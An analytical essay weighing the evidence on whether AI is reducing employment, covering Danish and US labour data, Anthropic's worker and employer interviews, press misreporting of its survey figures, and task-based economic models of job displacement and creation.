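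Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots earned about the same as comparable workers who did not. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their hours did not change.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, as researchers had in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which hired and lost young workers at the same rates as other workplaces. If employers had been replacing juniors with chatbots, the decline should have been concentrated at the workplaces that encouraged their use.

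AI could still have played a part. Employers might hold back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they use it yet. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts somewhat against this, in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities changed their beliefs but not their hiring plans. AI could also reduce demand across a whole trade. If companies write their own advertisements with a chatbot, a marketing agency loses work whether or not its staff use one, and comparing agencies with each other would not reveal the loss.

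The Danish records also end in December 2024. They cover people who asked chatbots for help, so they can't show what happens when an employer has AI agents work for hours on their own.

### What a null result can exclude

Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Unemployment figures can miss job losses especially easily, because people who lose a job usually find another or give up looking. Suppose 3% of workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs to AI, spread evenly over three years, and each was unemployed for three months. At any one time, only about 0.25% of the group would be unemployed because of AI.

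On the same assumptions, 12% of the exposed group would have had to lose their jobs over the three years for the rise to reach one percentage point, roughly the smallest rise that Massenkoff and McCrory could detect. When Meng and Chen repeated the comparison, the gap had grown by 0.21 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.58. That result is compatible with no effect or with a loss of several jobs in every hundred.

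Studies that measure employment directly avoid this problem but have other problems. Meng and Chen asked whether such studies could rule out a deliberately pessimistic scenario, in which employers cut jobs to match every hour AI saves. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours, which works out to about 21 minutes saved per hour of use.

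Their model can be written as

change in log employment = −*q* × *h*,

where *h* is the share of an occupation's working time that people spend using AI, and *q* measures how strongly employment responds. If employers cut jobs by exactly the time saved, *q* is about 0.36. In an occupation where people use AI for a tenth of their working time, employment would then fall by about 3.5%.

Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale University, one of the best-known studies to find no clear effect on jobs. The largest value of *q* consistent with the data was 0.39, which would mean a fall of about 3.8% in the same occupation. The pessimistic scenario's value of 0.36 is below that limit, so the result cannot exclude it. A second comparison, originally by Chandar, gave a limit of 0.45, also above its benchmark of 0.35.

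The difference between 0.36 and 0.39 is small, and other assumptions could easily change it. Meng and Chen assume, for example, that the time people spend using AI is proportional to their occupation's observed exposure, although that score does not measure time. They also made some of their choices after seeing the results. Their more general point does not depend on the exact numbers. As long as people use AI for only about a twentieth of their working time, job cuts would be hard to see in national data even if employers converted all the time saved into cuts.

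That scenario is possible but not very likely, because most Danish users put the time they saved into other work. The null results are strong evidence against a collapse in employment in exposed occupations, but only weak evidence against losses of a few per cent.

### What managers said about hiring

Interviews with employers can reveal decisions years before they show up in national statistics. For its November study, Anthropic held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

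Most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company had an AI agent check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided to do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries.

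The reviewers whom the first company never hired probably have other jobs, and none of them knows that AI cost them this one.

*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies also cut back on contractors, particularly those abroad. American employment data would not show a contractor in Manila losing a client in Chicago. The December interviews could have included such a loss, since they were not limited to Americans.

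Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, so the "two thirds" figure doesn't estimate the share across American business. All of them were paying customers, so the sample would miss companies that tried Claude and found no use for it. The interviewees also had to judge how many people they would have hired without AI, which nobody can check. A manager whose sales are weak may prefer to attribute a smaller hiring plan to AI. Some companies said AI had led them to hire more, and interviewees generally said its main value was getting more work done, not cutting costs.

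### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that junior people made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, that share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

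The number of juniors at Anthropic may have grown even as their share fell, because the company roughly tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000, for example, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 210 to 420. The share can also fall when juniors are promoted.

AI seems to have affected hiring decisions. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), advertisements for junior positions had fallen especially sharply since December 2025. By August, the AI agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked.

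Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy, but it could also be a poor guide. It builds the AI, has unusually enthusiastic staff and can attract experienced engineers whom most employers could not, so it may need fewer juniors anyway. It also benefits commercially from showing how much work its agents can do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock-market listing.

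Still, the finding is unflattering to a company that has to persuade the public that its products are good for workers. It also agrees with what other companies told Anthropic in November, but the two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

### How the fears fit the evidence

The December interviews and the employment data match most clearly on young people. Early-career respondents felt threatened more often than senior ones, and researchers have found a decline in the employment data for people in their early twenties. Anthropic made this connection in its April report, citing signs of slower hiring it had found earlier.

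The survey matches the employment studies less closely than it first appears, because its measure of job threat concerned people's current roles, while the studies mostly found that young people were failing to get jobs. A junior programmer with a secure position may be in no danger from a hiring freeze, but will have more trouble finding the next job and may have friends who cannot find a first one. A student who told the interviewer that AI was closing off their profession was describing something close to what the payroll records show, though AI may not be the cause.

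The unemployment figures and the company interviews give less support to a fear that AI is already causing mass layoffs. The difference in worry between occupations is harder to test. The published slope suggests that about five more people in a hundred felt threatened in the most exposed quarter of respondents than in the least exposed quarter. If all five lost their jobs within a year and each took three months to find another, unemployment in the exposed group would average about 1.3 points higher that year. Massenkoff and McCrory's method might just detect that. If only one of the five lost their job, the rise would be about a quarter of a point, and the method would probably miss it.

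Past data cannot refute a fear about the future. The engineer who worried about losing the job "eventually" could be right even if no programmer had yet lost one to AI. Most of the records also stop before the period respondents were worried about. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American benefit claims end in October 2025, two months before the interviews.

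## How the press and researchers received the study

Trade journalists who covered the April report wrote mostly about an apparent contradiction in the survey, that the people who gained most from AI were also among the most afraid of it. They paid little attention to employment records.

CIO's *The AI workplace paradox* (2026), a reprint of a Computerworld article, was subtitled "Higher productivity, higher anxiety" and came out two days after Anthropic's report. Anthropic thought the two were compatible because people whose tasks were taking less and less time had reason to be unsure about their role.

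The article quotes two outside analysts. Thomas Randall of Info-Tech Research Group pointed out that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund estimate what share of tasks AI could perform in future, while Anthropic asked workers about their experience now. Randall also thought that people who gain new abilities from AI seem to feel better about it than people who only get faster, and advised technology leaders to plan for that. Anthropic's main text doesn't make this comparison, so it doesn't support the advice.

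Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research was more concerned about beginners. AI is taking over documentation, basic coding and routine analysis, the tasks people have traditionally started with. "What you begin to lose is not the job," Gogia said. "It is the path into the job." Companies may notice only years later, when they run short of mid-level experts. The interviews did not measure this loss of entry-level work, but it fits the hiring data better than layoffs would.

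The Decoder led with the finding that new abilities ranked ahead of speed, and with creative workers who felt left behind. It also gave the clearest warning about the sample, and doubted the "non tech guy" who said he was now a full-stack developer.

### How the findings changed in retelling

Anthropic wrote that one fifth of respondents voiced concern about displacement. Some worried in the abstract, and others said AI was already automating parts of their jobs. CIO merged the two groups, writing that one fifth had expressed concern, "noting that their job, or at least aspects of it, is being taken over". Okoone's *Workers face an AI-driven productivity–anxiety paradox*, which seems to draw on CIO's article, omitted the concern and reported that one in five respondents "said automation is already taking over part of their work".

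Anthropic never counted people who had lost part of their work to AI. The closest figure it published is the 4% in March who had experienced displacement or seen it first-hand. Losing part of one's work is milder than displacement, so the true share could be higher, but nothing in the April report supports a figure of 20%.

*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, by Happy Bhati of Northeastern University, makes a subtler mistake by applying the one-fifth figure only to workers in AI-exposed jobs. The figure may still be roughly right for them, because general worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across job categories. But a reader would probably assume that people in less exposed jobs voiced that worry much less often.

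CIO reported that 48% of users cited new abilities and 40% of workers cited speed, but did not mention that Anthropic calculated both shares only among people who mentioned productivity effects. If those people are the 58% of respondents who gave a clear indication of their productivity, about 28% of all respondents described new abilities and 23% described speed.

The Decoder's article and David Eberly's *Increased AI Exposure Is Changing Perceptions of Job Security and Productivity*, written for a trade publication, both used the correct denominator. But both said respondents had named new abilities as their "biggest" or "main" benefit, when the interviewer had not asked anyone to rank benefits. Claude sorted people's remarks into types afterwards, which neither these articles nor CIO's mentioned.

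Eberly also turned percentage points into percentages, writing that for every 10% increase in exposure, the sense of risk goes up by about 1.3%. If 7% of people in an occupation with 40% exposure feel threatened, the rate on Anthropic's line would be 8.3% at 50% exposure. Taken literally, Eberly's version means that raising exposure by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, would raise the rate to 7.09%. Exposure would then have to grow more than 3,000-fold for worry to triple, yet Eberly correctly reports in the same paragraph a threefold difference between the most and least exposed groups.

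Eberly claims that higher exposure goes with "measurable increases in productivity", but Anthropic's web page compares productivity by pay and occupation, not by exposure, and the gains were self-reported.

### Percentages with no visible source

Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Research* (2026) came out on the same day as the April report and attributes many percentages to it. The article reads like an automated expansion of Anthropic's social media announcement. None of the figures in the left column below appears on Anthropic's web page for the study.

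| Figure in the article | Nearest result on Anthropic's page |
|---|---|
| 48% worry about job displacement and income inequality | "One fifth" voiced concern about displacement |
| 62% are optimistic that AI will raise productivity and create jobs | About 55% reported a productivity gain; no figure on job creation |
| 70% of people aged 18 to 34 expect AI to improve career prospects by 2030 | No results by age; early-career respondents worried more than senior ones |
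| 42% say retraining programmes are inadequate | Nothing on retraining |

The only 48% figure on Anthropic's page is the share of people who described new abilities, among those who mentioned productivity. The claim about young people is especially misleading because Anthropic found the opposite pattern by career stage.

A reader who knows the polls might not suspect the 48% figure, because it falls between the one fifth in the interviews and the 64% of Americans who marked job loss on a list of harms. Blockchain.News also says the survey covered urban and rural populations, which makes volunteers who all use one product sound like a cross-section of the public.

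### Whether AI interviews are qualitative research

Academic criticism focused on the March report, and especially on Anthropic's belief that it had conducted the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* found the claim plausible on headcount, but cautioned that the earlier projects, which recorded genocide survivors and people in poverty, had a different depth and more at stake. (The article also describes the most common wish as closer to "give me my life back" than to being more productive. That holds only if one adds several smaller groups together, because the largest single group wanted relief from routine tasks.)

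The Penn State researchers Cotter and colleagues object to the word "qualitative". They say an AI interviewer can collect qualitative data, meaning text instead of numbers, but cannot carry out qualitative inquiry, which explores what people's experiences mean to them. Human interviewers notice tone and demeanour, can change course, and can reflect on how their own background affects what they hear and what people choose to tell them. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk about debt more easily to an interviewer who did too. In Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Cotter adds that Anthropic seemed to "misunderstand (or misconstrue)" what qualitative research is, a problem she says researchers also encounter in peer review and the media.

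*Compacting*, by the newsletter writer benn, quotes an appendix to the March report in which Anthropic says respondents shared griefs and money troubles that its human researchers rarely hear about. Anthropic thinks this is partly because it is easier to be vulnerable when nobody is on the other end. Both accounts could be right about different people. A translator who has lost clients might tell a machine that they feel ashamed, but tell another translator more about how the trade has changed.

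benn thinks the greater loss is to the researchers. The World Bank's poverty study sent local teams into 23 countries, where they often wrote up their notes until dawn. A team in Uzbekistan said the study's most important finding was the team's new sympathy for its own people, and a note-taker in Bosnia cried during a discussion. Almost 400 people worked on that project over two years, while about 25 people at Anthropic finished theirs in three months. benn asks whether it still counts as listening when one machine holds the conversation and another condenses it.

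These objections matter less for the April report than for the March one. Massenkoff and Huang used the interviews mainly to count things, and described their approach as qualitative data giving rise to quantitative hypotheses. Whether a researcher felt sympathy for a frightened programmer has no bearing on how worry varies with exposure, though it may matter a good deal for understanding what that programmer feared.

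A commenter on the Penn State article asked what else researchers should do when a study needs so many interviews. At 10 to 15 minutes each, 80,508 interviews would take 13,000 to 20,000 hours. A hundred full-time interviewers could finish them in about five weeks, though together they would need to speak 70 languages. A few hundred human-led interviews would be enough to show whether people talk about their jobs differently to a person than to an AI.

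### A company studying its own customers

flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects that Anthropic's own staff wrote the April report, that the respondents were customers who volunteered, and that the interviews ran inside Anthropic's product. The blogger thinks the company wants "the public to believe something, which is usually called marketing".

The study also relied on Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers and on Claude's usage records for the exposure scores. The people Anthropic thanks for feedback and direction include Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. Most people who use AI use other products. Yin and Ogut cite a survey of 1,785 Americans who use AI at work, of whom 12.3% used Claude.

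Anthropic has a clear commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), an article about an earlier Anthropic study, noted that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. A political motive is harder to document. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A survey in which many users fear losing work to AI could help persuade governments to take his warning seriously. However, the study Axios covered described AI as mostly helping people with their jobs, so Anthropic's economists don't simply repeat what its chief executive says.

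Anthropic also has some reason to want accurate answers, because it describes its interviewer as a tool for user research, and a business that misreads its customers will build the wrong products. But this does not give it a reason to publish all the results.

One passage in the April report's discussion leans towards promotion. Anthropic writes that most respondents reported that "Claude enhanced their capabilities". But the interviewer had asked about AI chatbots in general, and Anthropic describes the productivity ratings as gains from AI. Respondents who use both Claude and ChatGPT may have been talking about ChatGPT. "Most" is also generous, since only 55% clearly reported a gain.

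Anthropic can fairly reply that it published results a marketing department would be unlikely to choose. A lawyer complained that the AI strayed from instructions every time, artists found it stifling, and a developer's managers had responded to AI by assigning harder work.

The results on fear are weaker evidence of Anthropic's candour. They are uncomfortable for a company that wants people to like its products, but they also suggest that the products are capable enough to replace workers. An employer deciding whether to buy Claude might be encouraged that the people with the biggest speedups are among the most worried about losing work.

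### The limits of disclosure

The April report plainly states the main weaknesses of its method and includes example prompts in its appendix. Many companies publish less than this about their customer research, and the disclosure shows that Anthropic did not hide the weaknesses of its sample.

The Decoder passed on the warning about the sample, but the articles by CIO and Eberly left it out. The caveats currently come near the end of the page. Anthropic could help more readers see them by putting them beside the key findings at the top, where journalists on a deadline will look first.

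Even with disclosure, readers must also rely on Anthropic's judgement. The March report describes its classifiers as "hand-validated" but gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate they were. According to benn, the company described the interviews it discarded as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". The reason is useful to know, but outsiders cannot check whether a person who answered the question about concerns with only "none" counted as extremely minimal.

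Readers also cannot see which comparisons Anthropic ran but did not report. The company already had the interviews when it published its exposure measure in March, and the main text of the April report mentions no analysis plan fixed in advance. A plan published beforehand would have settled whether Anthropic chose the measure to fit the interviews. There is no sign that it did, and the measure had an obvious use of its own in studying employment.

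Independent analysis would help more than further caveats. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic limited its review of their work to user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings inconvenient for the company. The accuracy review deserves the most scrutiny, because a company and its critics may disagree about what is accurate. Still, such terms would let someone with no stake in the result choose which comparisons to publish.

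Other researchers are trying to study AI use without relying on the companies' own analyses. Shayne Longpre, who co-led a project called the AI Observatory, says in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that "no single company report tells the whole story". The project combined 24,521 conversations that 5,000 people had with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, between 2023 and 2025. Its collection is much smaller than Anthropic's and records what people asked the models to do, not whether they feared for their jobs.

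## Does the survey point to net job creation?

No named commentator seems to have argued outright that the April report is a sign AI will create more jobs than it destroys, though one could read it that way. Werner comes closest in *AI & the Economy*, an article on the trade site Rocking Robots. He writes that gains in speed compress existing work, while gains in scope create new value and "potentially new roles". Werner doesn't say how many roles, or whether they would outnumber the ones AI removes.

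The analysts whom CIO quoted didn't claim net job creation either. Gogia expected roles to grow by absorbing neighbouring tasks, a "redistribution of effort" that affects people who already have jobs.

The unsigned Blockchain.News article has the most optimistic wording, giving an untraceable figure of 62% who expect AI to raise productivity and create jobs. It adds that AI could create 97 million jobs by 2025, citing a 2020 World Economic Forum report. The article appeared after 2025 had ended, and it gives no figure for jobs lost.

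In January 2026, before the April report came out, Axios wrote that many researchers find AI more likely to create jobs than destroy them, as earlier technologies did. The article was about an older Anthropic study of Claude conversations.

### The case for optimism

The April report could support a reasonable case for net job creation. About four fifths of respondents voiced no concern about displacement. Among those who mentioned productivity, more described doing new things than doing old things faster. Some respondents had started businesses. If AI lets people do work that nobody was doing before, total work grows, and new businesses that do well may eventually hire.

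However, the survey did not count jobs created or lost, and the fact that four fifths of respondents did not voice this fear is weak evidence about total employment. Even if all of them were right to feel safe, job losses among a small minority can have a large effect on employment. If 5% of workers lost their jobs and found no others, US unemployment would more than double from June's 4.2%.

Gains in scope don't necessarily mean new jobs. Suppose ten people each use AI to take on a tenth of a colleague's work, and the company then dismisses that colleague. All ten could truthfully tell an interviewer that AI had widened what they can do, even though the company would have one fewer job.

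Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's November company interviews, describes a chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience who used AI to write software that monitors filtration rates. This expanded the inspector's job without adding a position, and a software firm may have lost a contract as a result.

AI does create some new tasks. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have therefore started building tools to keep track of the agents and monitoring what they do, so these new tasks have gone to people who already worked there.

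Companies can also produce more without hiring more. Huxiu reports that among the AI uses with a clear benefit in the November interviews, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, yet most of the companies were hiring less. Neely cites the software company ServiceNow, whose finance chief said in October that working more efficiently allowed it to hire fewer people.

### When a new business adds a job

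Many of the entrepreneurs in the April report work alone, and Anthropic calls them "solopreneurs" in a footnote. A one-person business provides one job at most, and arguably none if the founder already has a paid job and runs the business in the evenings.

Using AI can also take work away from others. One respondent used AI for social media because hiring a manager would have been over budget. If the respondent couldn't have afforded any help, nobody lost work. If they would otherwise have paid a freelancer for a few hours a week, AI replaced some paid work. And if the posts bring in enough customers, the business may eventually be able to afford a manager.

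A start-up mentioned by Huxiu said it would need four times as many staff without AI. If it has five employees, AI may have eliminated 15 jobs, or it may have created five, since a company that had to pay 20 people might never have opened. The answer depends on what the founders would have done without AI, and the December interviewer had no set question about that.

### Displacement and new tasks

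In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo set out the standard economic account of how technology changes the demand for labour. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper, so the economy grows and needs more labour for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). For example, the railways and factories of the 19th century needed conductors, machinists and managers, and computers created work for programmers and database designers.

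Acemoglu and Restrepo place all tasks on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, workers' share of income is

*N* − *I*.

If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, workers receive 60% of income. If AI then takes over more tasks and *I* rises to 0.5, their share falls to 50%. Workers' total pay equals output multiplied by this share, so output would have to grow by 20% (0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2) to keep that total unchanged. If new tasks also raise *N* to 1.05, the share is 55%, and output would have to grow by only about 9%.

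Output may not grow that much. If AI does a task only slightly more cheaply than the person it replaces, that person loses the work while customers save very little. Economists call this "so-so automation". Even when total pay does rise, the increase can come from higher wages rather than more jobs.

In this model, the reinstatement effect requires tasks that are new to the economy and that people do better than machines. The gains in scope in the April report are different. A delivery driver who builds an online shop is doing something new for that occupation, but web developers have done it for decades.

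The historical evidence is mixed. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that over the three decades before their study, displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed down. AI might also differ from earlier technologies. According to Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2026 that AI acts as a general substitute for labour. If it can also do the new tasks, there may be little work left for displaced workers to move into.

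### A recent model of AI and jobs

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, apply this approach to the years up to 2030. They include a "reinstatement ratio" ρ, the number of new tasks for people as a fraction of the tasks that AI automates. If AI automates 10% of tasks and ρ is 0.4, people end up with

(1 − 0.4) × 10% = 6%

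fewer tasks.

AI can reduce the number of tasks people do without reducing the number of jobs. In the model, AI affects only office, sales, professional and management work. As the economy grows, other occupations such as construction need more workers, and displaced office workers can move into them. But changing occupations takes time, so unemployment rises. In the mildest of the paper's three scenarios, it rises by 0.1 percentage points by 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives unemployment rates of 4.6% for the middle scenario and nearly 12% for the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI creates essentially no new jobs to replace the ones it eliminates (Fortune, 2026).

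Unemployment rises in all three scenarios, but this isn't evidence that AI will destroy jobs on balance. Korinek and colleagues limit ρ to between 0 and 1, so AI can never create more tasks for people than it automates, and they assume that the labour force is the same size with or without AI. They also don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

### The same worry in two towns

An invented example shows why the survey cannot settle the question. Two towns each have 1,000 workers, including 200 bookkeepers. In December an interviewer talks to everyone, and 200 people in each town say they worry about losing work to AI. AI then takes over half of all bookkeeping tasks, so 100 bookkeepers can do what 200 did before.

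| Change in the number of jobs | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over half of the bookkeeping | −100 | −100 |
| Clients buy more bookkeeping because it is cheaper | +40 | +10 |
| Clients spend their savings on other things | +45 | +20 |
| Bookkeepers get new tasks, such as auditing the AI | +35 | +10 |
| **Total** | **+20** | **−60** |

Northtown ends up with 1,020 jobs and Southtown with 940. People in both towns gave the same answers in December because they had the same AI and the same reasons to worry. The towns differ in how much more bookkeeping clients wanted once it got cheaper (40% more in Northtown and 10% more in Southtown), where the savings went, and how many new tasks appeared. The bookkeepers could not have known any of this when the interviewer asked.

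The total is also sensitive to small changes. If new tasks had brought Northtown 15 jobs instead of 35, it would have broken even.

### Whether the worry foretells job losses

Others might read the survey as a warning that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. Anthropic calls the large share of economic concerns "a strong signal in itself", though it doesn't say this signals a net loss of jobs. Werner goes further and concludes that people's instincts about how AI will affect their roles are broadly accurate.

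This reading has some merit. Workers see what AI can do in their own jobs before statisticians do, and respondents worried more in occupations where people use Claude for more of the work. Early-career respondents were also more worried, and young people have found it harder to get jobs in occupations exposed to AI.

But people can be right about their own jobs and wrong about the total, or have no view of it. In both towns, a bookkeeper who predicted in December that AI would take their job could have been right. Most of those who worried were thinking of existing jobs they could picture losing. Nobody can tell an interviewer that they expect to be hired by a café that will open in two years because local firms are spending less on their accounts. Interviews therefore pick up displacement much more readily than the two effects that offset it.

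Some surveys do ask for a forecast of the whole economy. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, people who expected higher unemployment may have been generalising from what they thought AI would do in their own jobs. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers of American adults into their model, employment in office and professional work fell by 4% by 2030, while the economy was 8% larger than it would have been without AI. Most displaced workers in such a scenario find work in other occupations.

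The survey is probably weak evidence about whether AI will create or destroy jobs on net. The finding that a fifth of Claude users are worried is evidence for a net loss only if that much worry is more common before a loss than before a gain. Suppose somebody starts out thinking a net gain and a net loss equally likely. If that much worry is 1.5 times as common before a loss, the chance of a net loss rises from 50% to 60%. If it is equally common, as in the two towns, the chance stays at 50%. Nobody can calculate the real ratio, because there are no comparable interviews from before earlier waves of automation, but it is probably not far above one.

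### Data that would help

Most of the employment studies compare exposed with unexposed occupations, and that comparison cannot answer the question either. In Northtown, bookkeeping jobs fall from 200 to 175 (12.5%), while all other jobs rise from 800 to 845 (5.6%). A study comparing the two groups would show a relative decline of 18 percentage points in bookkeeping, even though the town gained 20 jobs overall.

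Researchers could instead compare whole towns or regions that use AI to different degrees, and count every job in them. The totals would reflect the jobs at the new café as well as the lost bookkeeping jobs. Researchers would need to allow for clients who spend their savings outside the region, and for other differences between regions, since those that take up AI early may have been growing faster anyway.

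To see whether AI is creating new tasks, economists can track new job titles and how many people hold them. Business registers linked to payroll records would show how many one-person firms later hire and how many close. To measure how much work these firms take from others, researchers would need data on the incomes of the freelancers and agencies the firms might otherwise have paid.

Anthropic could collect some of this in its monthly survey by asking whether people have hired anyone since they started using AI, whether they have stopped paying someone for work that AI now does, and whether they would have started their business without it. The answers would come only from Claude users and would miss the people those users had stopped paying.

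Even good data might be hard to interpret for a few years. Korinek and colleagues point out that the effects on the labour market so far are small, as one would expect whether AI's impact will stay modest or a much larger change has only just begun.
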